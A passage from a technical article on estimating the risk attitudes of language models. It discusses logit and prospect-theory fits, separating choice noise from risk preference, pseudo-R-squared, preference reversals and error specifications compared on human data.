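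A logit fit has no best answer in this case. As s shrinks, the log-likelihood keeps rising towards zero without reaching it. The software stops when s hits a limit set by the researcher or when the improvement is too small to register. The value of r it prints may depend mostly on where the search began, so the sensible result to report is the interval for r. Only new menus can narrow that interval. Adding sure payments of $9.50 and $10.50 would cut it to between about −0.27 and 0.25 if the model again chooses the gamble over the smaller payment and the larger payment over the gamble.

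A researcher should also check that the model is this consistent. Ten identical answers in ten calls are compatible with a chance of up to 26% that the next answer will differ.

Ge and colleagues met this problem when they compared 20 models, which fell into two groups. The reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, behaved much like an agent that maximises expected payoff, and the best-known of them had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with that agent. The conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, had correlations below 0.5, and their choices depended heavily on the order of the options.

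The researchers fitted the choices with a version of prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge gains and losses separately and distort probabilities. Each payoff x has the value x^σ, so σ = 1 is risk neutrality and σ corresponds to 1 − r. The parameter γ describes how probabilities are distorted, with γ = 1 meaning no distortion. A precision parameter β, the inverse of the noise scale, multiplies the difference in value between the options. To prevent numerical problems, the researchers scaled the payoffs and kept every parameter between 0.01 and 1,000. For several reasoning models, the fitted β was exactly 1,000, the upper limit.

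The menus presented each of three pairs of options once as gains and once as losses. The last column shows which values of σ explain a risk-neutral agent's choice if γ = 1.

| Riskier option | Safer option | Risk-neutral choice | Values of σ that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | riskier | above 0.73 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | riskier | above 0.63 |
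| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | safer | below 1.24 |

A model that always maximises expected payoff could therefore have any σ between 0.73 and 1.24, which covers mild risk aversion and mild risk seeking. Letting γ vary widens the range further. For GPT-5.1, the main estimate is σ = 0.87 with γ = 0.81. But Ge and colleagues report 95% intervals of 1.28 to 1.35 for σ and 1.14 to 1.22 for γ, neither of which contains the corresponding estimate. Both combinations of σ and γ predict the same choice on every menu, so the data fit both equally well.

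DeepSeek-R1's precision for gains has an interval from 832 to 832 because of how Ge and colleagues computed it. They simulated new data from the fitted model and re-estimated the parameters each time. A nearly deterministic model produces nearly the same choices in every simulation, so the search can return the same values every time, even though many others would fit as well. Ge and colleagues warn against treating the parameters as precise.

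Holding the noise constant gives worse estimates. A check that set β to 1 and estimated a single set of the other parameters produced a σ of 338 for GPT-5.1, which would imply an implausibly large appetite for risk.

### Do conversational models dislike risk, or choose less consistently?

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Chat have the same estimated σ, 0.86, but their precision for gains is 832 and 181, respectively. On these estimates, the reasoning model is less noisy and no less risk-averse. The match may be a coincidence, since σ is loosely determined, but a difference in noise alone could produce much of the contrast between the two groups. Some of that noise is probably position bias, because the fitted formula has no term for the order of the options.

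Counting safe choices would not separate noise from risk preference. A risk-neutral agent takes the safer option in one pair out of three when the pairs involve gains, and in two out of three when they involve losses. Noise pulls both shares towards one half, so a noisy risk-neutral model would look more cautious about gains and more willing to gamble over losses than a precise one. Prospect theory predicts the same pattern for people, but here noise alone would produce it.

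Loss aversion is even harder to separate from noise. The usual version of prospect theory values a loss of x at −λx^σ, where λ above 1 means that losses weigh more heavily than gains. If every payoff on the menu is a loss, λ multiplies both options, and the choice probability becomes

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−βλ(V(A) − V(B)))),

where V is the value of an option when λ = 1. Only the product βλ matters. An agent with λ = 2 and β = 50 makes exactly the same choices as one with λ = 1 and β = 100, so no number of pure-loss menus can tell strong loss aversion from low noise.

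Choices from menus with only gains reveal β, because λ has no effect there, but adding these menus solves the problem only if the agent is equally noisy about gains and losses. If it takes more care when it may lose money, the estimate of λ will measure the extra care. Ge and colleagues dropped λ from their main model and used separate precision parameters for gains and losses, but they treat the ratio of the two as a stand-in for loss aversion, which brings the ambiguity back. For example, when Claude Haiku 4.5 saw lists of past payoffs instead of stated probabilities, its precision was 4.8 for gains and 23 for losses. It may have weighed losses nearly five times as heavily as gains, or answered the questions about losses more consistently.

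Menus that mix gains and losses can separate the two. Suppose an agent with σ = 1 can accept or refuse a 50-50 gamble that wins $12 or loses $10. The gamble is worth $1 if λ = 1, so the agent should usually accept, but it is worth −$4 if λ = 2, so the agent should usually refuse regardless of how noisy its choices are.

The choice between these two versions changed the results more for people than for most models. With λ and a single β, the estimated σ for the 360 human participants was 0.04, which indicates strong risk aversion. With separate precision for gains and losses, it was 0.87. The average squared error was 0.004 in both cases.

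### Can noise cause real risk aversion?

Noise can hide an agent's attitude to risk, but the economists Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford argue in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2021) that it can also create one. In their theory, people care only about the average payoff, but they perceive amounts of money imprecisely and allow for that imprecision when they choose.

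Suppose an agent chooses between a sure amount C and a chance p of a larger amount X. It perceives the logarithm of each amount with a random error of variance N. It also knows from experience that the logarithms of such amounts vary around a typical value with variance V. Its best guess is a compromise between what it perceives and what is typical, with a weight on perception of

b = V/(V + N).

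Because both guesses move towards the typical value, the agent underestimates how much larger X is than C. It picks the gamble when b times the perceived difference in logarithms exceeds ln(1/p). It is therefore equally likely to pick either option when

X/C = (1/p)^(1/b).

A CRRA agent is indifferent when p·X^(1−r) = C^(1−r), which gives X/C = (1/p)^(1/(1−r)). The two formulas are identical if r = 1 − b = N/(V + N), so the agent's measured risk aversion equals the share of noise in the variation it perceives. With b = 0.8, the agent is indifferent between a sure $10 and a 50% chance of $23.78, and a researcher would estimate r = 0.2.

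In a logit model with symmetric errors, noise flattens the choice curve but doesn't move the indifference point. Here noise does move it, so even an estimator that perfectly separates r from s would give r = 0.2. That estimate describes the agent's choices correctly, but whether it counts as a preference depends on one's theory, since the agent would be risk-neutral if it perceived the amounts accurately.

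The theory needs some adjustment for language models. If a researcher repeats an identical prompt, the model computes nearly the same internal representation of $16 every time, so random misperception can't explain why its answers vary from call to call. Misperception could still affect answers when the wording of the prompt changes, or when the model garbles a number in its written reasoning. Training on human text might also have taught the model to copy the cautious choices of people who perceive amounts imprecisely.

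Ge and colleagues' payoff histories offer an indirect test, because a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs is harder to take in than a stated probability. The four best-known conversational models all became much less precise about gains when given these histories. If imprecision caused caution, σ should have fallen. Instead, it rose for three of them, from 0.79 to 1.53 in the case of GPT-4.1, and barely fell for DeepSeek-Chat. This is weak evidence against the theory, since the histories obscure the probabilities more than the payoffs, and the statistical model fitted these choices poorly.

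A more direct test would be to give the model the expected value of each option along with the menu. If its risk aversion disappears, the cause was probably difficulty calculating expected values, and giving the model a calculator would help more than training it to have a different risk attitude.

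## What does a poor fit say about whether a preference exists?

Estimating r or σ assumes that the agent has a risk attitude. Maximum likelihood returns a value for any set of answers, even random ones, so researchers also check how well the fitted model predicts the choices. A poor fit has at least five possible causes, so researchers who conclude from it that the language model has no preference may be wrong.

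| Cause of the poor fit | What the answers look like | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong utility function | Repeated calls give steady shares, and the misses vary with the payoffs or probabilities | Fit a more flexible utility function |
| Wrong error model | The formula predicts which option is more popular, but not by how much | Compare the misses on easy and hard menus, and at low and high stakes |
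| Several stable preferences | Each wording gives consistent answers, but the wordings disagree | Fit each wording separately |
| Choices near indifference | Shares are close to one half | Improve one option slightly and check whether its share rises |
| No preference | Answers ignore the payoffs or follow the labels | Improve one option greatly, and swap the labels |

Pooling data can make a language model whose risk attitude depends on wording look like one that chooses at random. Suppose a model acts as if r = 0 when the prompt describes a gamble as an investment and as if r = 2 when the prompt describes it as a bet. The researcher offers a 50-50 chance of $4 or $16 against a sure $7, $8 or $9. Under the first wording, the gamble is equivalent to a sure $10, so the model always takes it. Under the second, it is equivalent to a sure $6.40, so the model never takes it. If the researcher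 pools equal numbers of choices from the two wordings, the model appears to take the sure payment half the time on every menu, as a coin-flipper would, even though fitting the wordings separately would predict every choice.

An agent that is nearly indifferent between a gamble and a sure payment can also choose like a coin-flipper, but only on some menus. Raising the sure payment to $17 distinguishes the two, because only the coin-flipper will still take the gamble half the time.

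### What pseudo-R-squared measures

The usual measure of fit for choice models is McFadden's pseudo-R-squared:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log L of the fitted model)/(log L of a coin flip)

The pseudo-R² is 0 if the fitted model predicts no better than a coin flip and 1 if it predicts every choice with certainty. An agent can therefore follow a model exactly and still get a low score. Suppose an agent follows a logit model that gives 60-40 odds on every menu, and the researcher knows the true parameters. The average log-likelihood per choice is 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.673, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.693 for a coin flip. The pseudo-R² is 1 − 0.673/0.693, or about 0.03, and no model of these choices can be expected to do better.

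| Odds on every menu | Highest expected pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| 50-50 | 0 |
| 60-40 | 0.03 |
| 70-30 | 0.12 |
| 80-20 | 0.28 |
| 90-10 | 0.53 |
| 99-1 | 0.92 |

A researcher can thus lower the score by choosing menus near the agent's indifference point, although those menus are the most informative about r.

An agent that always answers "A" picks the safer option exactly half the time if the researcher presents every menu in both orders. A model based on payoffs therefore scores 0, even though the agent's answer never varies. Adding a term for the label raises the score to 1. If the researcher instead always lists the safer option first, the same agent appears extremely risk-averse and the payoff model scores close to 1, so a high score doesn't prove that an agent has a risk preference.

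Repeated calls make the score easier to interpret, because the observed shares determine the highest score possible. In the earlier example, an agent chose a sure $6 over the gamble three times out of ten, a sure $7 seven times and a sure $8 nine times. Predicting those shares exactly gives a pseudo-R² of 0.256, and the fitted logit reached 0.255, so its fit was almost perfect.

### Did prospect theory fail, or only the formula?

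In *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used fit statistics to judge whether prospect theory describes language models. They gave five small open models 35 menus from an earlier study of people in Vietnam. Each menu had a safer option labelled K and a riskier one labelled U. The models answered each menu 256 times at a temperature of 0.7, with instructions not to reason. The researchers then estimated the curvature of the value function (σ), loss aversion (λ) and probability distortion (γ).

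The study treated a fit as unreliable if the predicted shares missed the observed ones by more than 0.20 on average. A pseudo-R² below 0.10 was taken to mean that prospect theory might be meaningless for that model. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B failed both tests.

| Model | Average error | Pseudo-R² | Score from matching every share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.332 | 0.092 | at least 0.41 |
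| Mistral 7B | 0.155 | 0.132 | at least 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.047 | 0.116 | at least 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.257 | 0.067 | at least 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.161 | 0.225 | at least 0.30 |

The last column uses Pinsker's inequality: a predicted share that is off by e lowers the log-likelihood per choice by at least 2e². For Llama, 2 × 0.332² is 0.22. Dividing by 0.693 gives 0.32, so a model that matched every observed share would score at least 0.092 + 0.32 = 0.41. Llama's choices were therefore fairly decisive, and the formula missed much of what determined them.

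One suspect is the choice formula itself, which has no noise scale:

P(K) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(K) − u(U))))

This model is a logit with s fixed at 1, so the estimate of σ reflects noise as well as curvature and is therefore biased. Recording the payoffs in cents instead of dollars would have changed the fit.

Suppose an agent follows prospect theory and never makes an error. It values x dollars at √x, doesn't distort probabilities, and weighs losses and gains equally. It takes the safer option on 17 of these 35 menus. Even with the agent's true parameters, the formula's predictions are off by 0.30 on average, because many of the utility gaps are smaller than 1 and the formula predicts frequent errors there. Maximum likelihood could probably reduce the average error, but only by misstating the agent's preferences. So a perfectly coherent agent could fail the test of average error.

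That agent would pass the pseudo-R² test, because its pseudo-R² is already 0.46 at the true parameters and maximum likelihood can only raise it. An agent much noisier than the formula assumes would have a low pseudo-R², but its errors would be small, because its shares would be near one half and a small σ would put the predictions there too. Llama and Qwen2.5 14B have both large errors and a low pseudo-R². A missing noise scale probably doesn't explain that combination by itself, but refitting the choices with s free would settle the question.

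The design suggests other explanations. K is the safer option in every menu, so a preference for the letter K can't be distinguished from caution. Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of the menus to reduce position bias, but shuffling doesn't remove a preference for a letter. They also kept the model's recent choices in the prompt, and their code repository, HKUST-KnowComp's *MarPT*, runs the lotteries as multi-turn conversations. The model might therefore repeat its previous answers, which the formula has no term for.

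A good fit needs checking too, as Qwen2.5 7B shows. Its average error is by far the lowest, and its published pseudo-R² of 0.116 is nearly the same as the 0.11 or so expected from an agent that followed the fitted formula exactly. But the fitted γ is 3.6, which gives a 10% chance a weight of about 0.03%. In the first 14 menus, the riskier option pays a large prize with 10% probability and $5 otherwise. The formula predicts that the model will choose the safer option 67% of the time whether that prize is $68 or $1,700. The model whose choices are predicted most accurately may therefore be the one least sensitive to the payoffs.

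Wang and colleagues also replaced the percentages with phrases such as "highly likely". In two of these conditions, the predictions missed by only about 7 points on average, but pseudo-R² was 0.056 and 0.075, so the same fit was both reliable and possibly meaningless by the study's standards. When phrases replaced the percentages in both options, pseudo-R² rose to about 0.34 for Llama and Qwen2.5 14B, the two models that had failed with numbers. The formula can describe their choices in one presentation and not in another, which is evidence of instability across wordings but doesn't show that these models lack preferences within each wording.

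### Tests that need no utility function

Researchers can test for a preference without assuming CRRA, prospect theory or any particular noise curve. The simplest test is to give the agent the same menu twice. If it chooses one option with probability p, its two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 52% at p = 0.6 and 82% at p = 0.9. Agreement measures noise but doesn't establish a preference, since an agent that answers "A" whatever the options are will always agree with itself.

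A better check is whether the agent responds to payoffs. If the sure payment rises, an agent that prefers more money should not take it less often. Fish and colleagues used two versions of this test to screen models. They measured how far each model's choices were from a step, where the model takes the gamble below some sure payment and refuses it above, and how far they were from the best-fitting curve that never falls as the sure payment rises. For example, an agent that takes sure payments of $6, $7 and $8 in 30%, 70% and 90% of trials doesn't form a step, but its choices fit a rising curve perfectly. An agent that fails only the step test may have a preference and a lot of noise. An agent that fails both has a more basic problem, unless it gave too few answers to show the curve. Dominance questions apply the same idea to menus where every agent should choose the same option.

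Transitivity tests whether choices fit a single ranking, but noise can produce cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, even when the agent has a ranking. For example, a logit agent that chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time will choose A over C 69% of the time. If it answers each of the three menus once, its answers form a cycle 22% of the time, compared with 25% for an agent that flips a coin. Single answers therefore barely distinguish the two agents, so the researcher has to repeat each menu and check whether the majority choices fit a single ranking. The logit agent's do, because its majority choices are A over B, B over C and A over C.

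*Incoherent Values?* uses a stricter version that makes one option slightly better. If a language model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. Suppose it usually takes a sure $8 over a gamble but usually takes the gamble over a sure $8.50. Since it presumably prefers $8.50 to $8, its preferences form a cycle. The preprint reports that language models are still some way from being fully coherent.

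Violating the axioms of expected utility, which are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, doesn't always mean that there is no preference. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of these axioms among language models, and fewer when the models used more reasoning. A cycle, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, is evidence against any ranking of the options. Independence says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shouldn't reverse the choice between them. A violation of it is evidence only against expected utility. Prospect theory allows such violations, and people often make them.

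When agents choose amounts instead of one of two options, economists can use revealed-preference tests. Suppose an agent has $12 to spend on two assets, each of which pays $1 a unit in one of two equally likely outcomes. When the first asset costs $1 and the second $2, the agent buys 2 units of the first and 5 of the second. When the prices are reversed, it buys 5 of the first and 2 of the second. In both cases it could have bought the other bundle for $9 and kept $3, so no utility function that rises with money can explain both purchases. An agent passes the test if its purchases contain no such contradiction, directly or through a chain of purchases. Fish and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues that applied such a test to GPT.

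Passing a consistency test doesn't show that the agent cares about risk. An agent that always spends everything on the first asset never contradicts itself, because a utility function that counts only that asset explains its purchases. Swapping the labels would expose this rule, just as it exposes an agent that always answers "A". Similarly, the models Buchanan and Foster tested had high transitivity, although all but one of the open models favoured the first option listed to varying degrees.

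The last check is whether different ways of asking give consistent results. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), language models rated how they would feel about the outcomes of gambles and chose between gambles and sure payments. Their ratings of single outcomes gave more weight to gains than to losses. That asymmetry largely disappeared in their choices, and predictive models built from the ratings did not reliably predict choices better than ordinary utility models. *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?* found that ratings of tasks also changed between free-form and structured answers. Both results suggest that the format can change the preference, although it can also change the noise.

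### Do choices and prices agree?

That distinction is central to a preregistered experiment from 2026 on preference reversals. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a gamble with a likely but modest prize, such as an 80% chance of $5, over one with an unlikely but large prize, such as a 20% chance of $20, but then put a higher price on the second gamble.

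The experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 on 28 such pairs and eight dominance checks. For each pair, a model chose between the two gambles in one session and gave a selling price for each gamble in a separate session. Each model answered every question ten times under each combination of three prompt formats and two reasoning settings, for a total of 25,920 calls.

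Let c be the share of choices that favour the likelier prize, and v the share of price comparisons that favour it, with ties split evenly. If we pair answers at random, the share of pairs that disagree is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

In the main format, this inconsistency averaged 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Pairs in which the model chose the gamble with the likelier prize but priced the other gamble higher made up 38.9 of the 48.4 points and 25.4 of the 30.7. Inconsistency was low on the dominance checks, so the models could generally tell a better gamble from a worse one.

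The inconsistency figure can't show a reversal on its own. An agent with c = v = 0.5 scores 50%, even though its choices and prices have the same distribution. The experiment therefore also used a lower bound on disagreement, the absolute difference between c and v, which should be zero if the agent has the same probabilities in both tasks. If 80% of choices favour the likelier prize and only 35% of price comparisons do, at least 45% of pairs must disagree, however they are matched. The bound averaged 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest.

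Sampling error accounts for some of this. If c and v were both one half, ten answers to each question would still produce an average gap of about 16 points. But sampling error should go in both directions equally often, so it doesn't explain why the models favoured the likelier prize more in choices than in prices.

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that one stable preference can produce different shares in the two tasks if the answers in one are noisier. If the noise is symmetric, a stable preference only requires the two shares, c and v, to be on the same side of one half. An agent with c = 0.95 and v = 0.6 passes this test, even though its inconsistency is at least 35%.

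The averages from the experiment are compatible with a stable preference of this kind. Suppose that on nine pairs in ten, an agent chose the likelier prize 87% of the time and priced it higher 52% of the time, and that on the other pairs these shares were 20% and 44%. The agent would favour the same gamble in choices and in prices on every pair, but its prices would be noisier. Its inconsistency would be 48.3% and its lower bound 33.9%, close to the results at the lowest settings. A similar mix can match the results at the highest settings. Ties could also produce a similar pattern. If an agent prices two gambles at the same expected value and always chooses the likelier prize, v is 0.5 and c is 1, which gives a lower bound of 50% with no contradiction.

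But the averages could hide real reversals. They could be the same if, on some pairs, the model almost always chose one gamble and almost always priced the other higher, and was consistent on the rest. The lower bound rules out equal probabilities in the two tasks. To rule out a stable preference with symmetric noise, the researcher has to check each pair and find that c and v are clearly on opposite sides of one half. Ten answers are too few for this, since a fair coin gives eight or more heads in ten about 5% of the time.

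The evidence from people is less clear than the reversal literature suggests. O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 323 experiments and found that only about 20% were statistically incompatible with stable preferences, under their strongest assumptions about noise and differences between people. With data linking each person's choices and prices, and assuming normal distributions, they rejected stability in roughly 80% of 84 groups, but choices were more risk-averse than prices in only about half of the groups. Language models make the question easier to study, because a researcher can collect hundreds of choices and prices from one agent and apply the one-half test to it directly.

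### Evidence for stable attitudes

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compares six models on three tasks: flying a drone in uncertain wind, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and investing money. In each task, the model rated the danger or risk from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted its decisions into five categories from most cautious to most aggressive. They then fitted a curve that predicts the decision from the rating. The curve's average height measures the model's risk attitude, and its slope measures how strongly the model responds to danger.

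Most models answered consistently when the researchers repeated a task. Averaged over the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common decision 99.7% of the time when danger ratings were similar, and Grok 4 did so 80.3% of the time. The models' ranking by risk attitude was identical in all three tasks, but only when the researchers excluded Grok 4, which was the most aggressive model with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Excluding a model weakens the result only slightly, because if the rankings were random, the chance that some five of the six models would keep the same order across three tasks is at most about 1 in 2,400.

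This stable ranking may not reflect attitudes to risk, because Sun and colleagues measure caution relative to each model's own danger rating. If two models make the same decision, but one rates the danger at 30 and the other at 60, the first looks more cautious. A model that consistently gives low ratings would therefore look cautious in every task. The slopes, unlike the attitudes, did not keep their order across tasks. This suggests that a noise scale estimated in one task may not apply to another, even if the risk attitude does.

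Poker offers evidence that doesn't depend on ratings. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of themselves. GPT-5.4 voluntarily put money into about 45% of hands, while the three most conservative models did so in about 18% to 23%. Play varied more between models than between sessions. Against other models, four of the six played much the same way, while GPT-5.4 became more aggressive and Gemini 3.1 Pro more cautious. These styles are stable, but playing more hands may reflect a better or worse judgement of the odds rather than a taste for risk. GPT-5.4 also won the most hands at the mixed tables.

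Fish and colleagues provide the broadest evidence, from 54 models. Their main analysis includes only the 29 that answered at least 95% of a set of risk-related reasoning questions correctly and behaved consistently enough on surveys, lotteries and real-life dilemmas. The other 25 don't necessarily lack preferences, since a model could fail because of weak arithmetic or inconsistency on a single type of question, and the cut-offs were a matter of judgement.

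Coherence rose with general capability on all eight measures, although the trend was weaker for small-stakes lotteries. Better calculation may explain part of this rise. The most common score on the small-stakes lotteries was exactly what an agent that maximises expected value would get. Such an agent is perfectly coherent, but it may be solving a maths problem instead of expressing an attitude to risk. Capable models could also fail the screens, as Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did when the researchers tested them later.

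Scores on different lottery tests tended to agree with each other, as did scores on different surveys, but lottery scores did not agree with survey scores. Most Claude models were relatively willing to take risks on the survey and relatively cautious with large lotteries. For instance, Claude Opus 5 said it would be fairly likely to go whitewater rafting but recommended a sure $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million. This pattern looks more like several stable attitudes toward risk than a lack of any stable attitude.

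The link between survey scores and the riskiness of a model's advice also held loosely for five newer models. Lottery scores did not predict the models' advice, but they did not predict people's preferences about advice either, so language models are not unusual in this respect. An r estimated from lotteries, however precise, may therefore describe only how a model answers lottery questions.

### What "having a preference" can mean

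Getting the same answer on repeated calls shows only that a language model has a habit. Its choices show a preference between lotteries, at least in a minimal sense, if they respond to payoffs in the right direction and still favor the same lottery when the labels are swapped, which rules out an agent that always answers "A". A noisy agent can meet this standard even if it takes the better option only 60% of the time.

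Estimating r requires more, because the choices must also fit one ranking. If the majority choices are transitive and a utility function predicts them on new menus, we can reasonably say that the model behaves as if it had that utility function. This claim applies only to choices in one format and requires no assumption about what happens inside the model. A pseudo-R² near the ceiling set by the observed shares is better evidence for the claim than a high pseudo-R² alone.

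A researcher can call r an attitude of the model, rather than of the model together with a prompt, only if estimates of r agree across wordings and ways of asking. The preference-reversal experiment does not settle whether they do for the four models it tested. If each format gives a different but stable answer, the researcher should report a separate r for each. Claiming that the model is cautious in general also requires evidence that the measure predicts behaviour in other settings. Fish and colleagues provide some evidence that survey scores predict advice, but none that lottery scores do.

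Some people use "preference" in a stronger sense, which requires that the agent will work to satisfy it. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* tested this by telling models that the quality of their writing would determine whether an outcome occurred. The models' paired choices between outcomes were coherent, but they wrote no better to save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake. A model can thus have a coherent ranking without trying harder for the outcomes it ranks highly. Estimating r requires only the ranking, so this result doesn't invalidate an estimate, but it is a reason not to infer from r how hard a model would work to avoid a risk.

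## Which error specification should a study of language model agents use?

Economists have compared error specifications on human choices. In two such comparisons, contextual utility, which divides each utility gap by the range of utilities in the menu, predicted new choices better than the versions without that correction. Its advantage came from menus whose payoffs differed in size or spread, so a different specification could predict best on other menus.

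### Two contests on human data

Wilcox ran the harder test on the choices of Orme and Hey's 80 subjects. Wilcox fitted several error models to choices from menus that paid £0, £10 and £20 or £0, £10 and £30, then used them to predict choices from menus that paid £10, £20 and £30. The subjects chose the safer lottery 76% of the time in the first two groups of menus but only 38% of the time in the third, although all three groups used the same probabilities. Wilcox estimated a separate utility for each payoff instead of assuming CRRA, let parameters differ between people, and added a small constant tremble to every model.

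The table gives log-likelihoods, so numbers closer to zero are better. The "fitted" columns cover all three groups of menus, and the "predicted" columns cover only the new payoffs.

| Error model | Expected utility, fitted | Expected utility, predicted | Rank-dependent utility, fitted | Rank-dependent utility, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −5,311 | −2,409 | −5,208 | −2,395 |
| Logit on the logarithm of utility | −5,449 | −2,373 | −5,306 | −2,450 |
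| Contextual utility | −5,297 | −2,303 | −5,190 | −2,281 |
| Random parameters | −5,348 | −2,357 | −5,218 | −2,336 |

Contextual utility came first in every column. On the fitted data, its lead over the ordinary logit was small enough to be due to chance. On the new payoffs, it led by 107 points with expected utility and 113 with rank-dependent utility, and both leads are very unlikely to be due to chance.

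The error model mattered more for prediction than the theory of preference did. Excluding the logit on logarithms, which fitted badly, switching from expected to rank-dependent utility improved the fitted score by at least 104 points, while switching error models improved it by at most 51. On the new payoffs, switching theories improved the score by at most 21 points, and switching error models improved it by up to 113. A researcher who compares only fitted scores could easily conclude that the error model matters little.

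Contextual utility with expected utility was the best specification, but it still predicted the 4,000 new choices poorly. Its pseudo-R² was 0.17 on those choices, relative to a coin flip's log-likelihood of −2,773, compared with 0.36 on the fitted data.

Drichoutis and Lusk compared probit and logit noise, each with and without the contextual correction. Each of their 84 students made ten choices from Holt and Laury's price list and ten more with every payoff five times larger. To test prediction, they left out one student at a time, fitted the model to the other 83, and scored it on the omitted student's 20 choices. The contextual correction improved this score by 25 points for the probit and 19 for the logit under expected utility, and by 45 and 32 under rank-dependent utility. A mixture of the two theories with probit noise and the contextual correction scored best.

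The two studies agree on the value of the correction, but they tested different kinds of prediction. Wilcox predicted how people would choose from new menus, while Drichoutis and Lusk predicted how new people would choose from the same menus. In a language model study, the second kind would mean predicting an untested model's choices from those of other models, which is rarely the goal.

### Why the winner depends on the menus

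If every menu has the same best and worst payoffs, the utility range is constant for each agent, and the noise scale absorbs it. The logit and contextual utility are then the same model, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Wilcox chose Orme and Hey's experiment because its payoffs varied between menus.

In Drichoutis and Lusk's experiment, the best and worst payoffs were the same in the first nine rows of each list. On those rows, the uncorrected model and contextual utility differ only in what they predict when payoffs become five times larger. Under expected utility with their probit estimate of r = 0.68, the uncorrected model predicts utility gaps 1.67 times larger and therefore fewer errors, while contextual utility predicts no change. Contextual utility fit better mostly because higher stakes did not reduce the students' errors as much as the uncorrected model predicted. A random-parameter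 model with CRRA also predicts no change with stakes, so it might have done just as well, but Drichoutis and Lusk did not test it. Neither comparison included a trembling-hand model on its own.

A specification that scores better can still produce implausible parameter estimates. Under expected utility, the contextual correction lowered Drichoutis and Lusk's probit estimate of r from 0.68 to 0.58. Under rank-dependent utility, it lowered r from 0.65 to −0.04, which is almost exactly risk-neutral. The students' caution was then explained by an extreme distortion of probabilities, in which they ignored any chance below about 20%. Across all their specifications, r ranged from −0.63 to 0.69.

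### Estimating a risk attitude and predicting new choices

Conte and Hey defended the logit against Apesteguia and Ballester's criticism in a 2018 note, *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*. They took the menus from the Danish experiment, simulated choices from a logit and from a random-parameter model, and fitted both models to each set of simulated choices. Both models included a tremble. They repeated this 1,000 times, with these average results:

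| Model that generated the choices | True r | r estimated by the logit | r estimated by the random-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.696 |
| Random parameter (mean of r) | 0.752 | 0.676 | 0.752 |

Each model recovered the true parameters only from data that it had generated. The correct model also had the higher log-likelihood, by an average of 80 points in the first row and 95 in the second, so a data set of this size can show which of the two is closer to the truth.

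The simulation can also be compared with the real Danish estimates, which were 0.66 with the logit and 0.75 with a random parameter. If the logit were true, the random-parameter estimate should have been about 0.70, nearly four standard deviations below the actual one. Both estimates are close to what the simulation produces when the random-parameter model is true. But the real data pooled 253 people with different risk attitudes, and pooled data can look just like data from one agent whose attitude varies. The same comparison on a single language model would not have this problem.

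Conte and Hey (2026), in *REDRUM*, extend the defence by arguing that estimating r and the noise scale together avoids distorting the estimate of r, because the noise scale absorbs changes in the size of the utility gaps. Distortion can arise when groups of menus have different effective scales but the researcher imposes one noise scale on all of them. In their simulations, letting the noise differ between groups made the estimates stable again and required few extra parameters.

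This doesn't contradict the reversals that Sung and Wincelberg proved, because those concern what a fitted model implies for other menus, while Conte and Hey want to recover r from the menus in a study. A logit with one noise scale for $10 menus and another for $1,000 menus may estimate r well, but it can't predict how noisy choices will be at $100,000 unless the researcher adds a rule linking noise to stakes. Contextual utility supplies such a rule, though the rule may be wrong.

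### Matching the specification to the agent

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared the Fechner, logit, trembling-hand and random-parameter error models on the same choices by language models. Buchanan and Foster, Ge and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all used only the logit. The following recommendations are therefore inferences from comparisons of error models on human choices and from how language models produce their answers.

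| Agent and data | Default | Rival to fit beside it |
|---|---|---|
| One-token answers with observed token logits | Logit, fitted to the token-logit gaps | Contextual utility, fitted to the same gaps |
| Sampled choices without reasoning | Logit with a tremble and a noise scale for each level of stakes | Contextual utility with a tremble |
| Nearly deterministic reasoning model | Trembling hand, with an interval for r | Random parameter with a tremble |
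| Agent acting over many steps | Logit with terms for the previous choice and payoff | Logit with r drawn once per episode |

A researcher who can observe token logits already knows the sampling noise, but not whether the gap between logits grows in proportion to the utility gap, as the logit assumes, or to the utility gap as a fraction of the menu's range, as contextual utility assumes. A graph of the order-corrected gaps also tests the trembling-hand model, which predicts that every gap is the same size (for example, 1.18 in favour of the better option when w = 0.47). Buchanan and Foster report that the log odds moved smoothly as they changed one portfolio step by step into another, which is evidence against that model.

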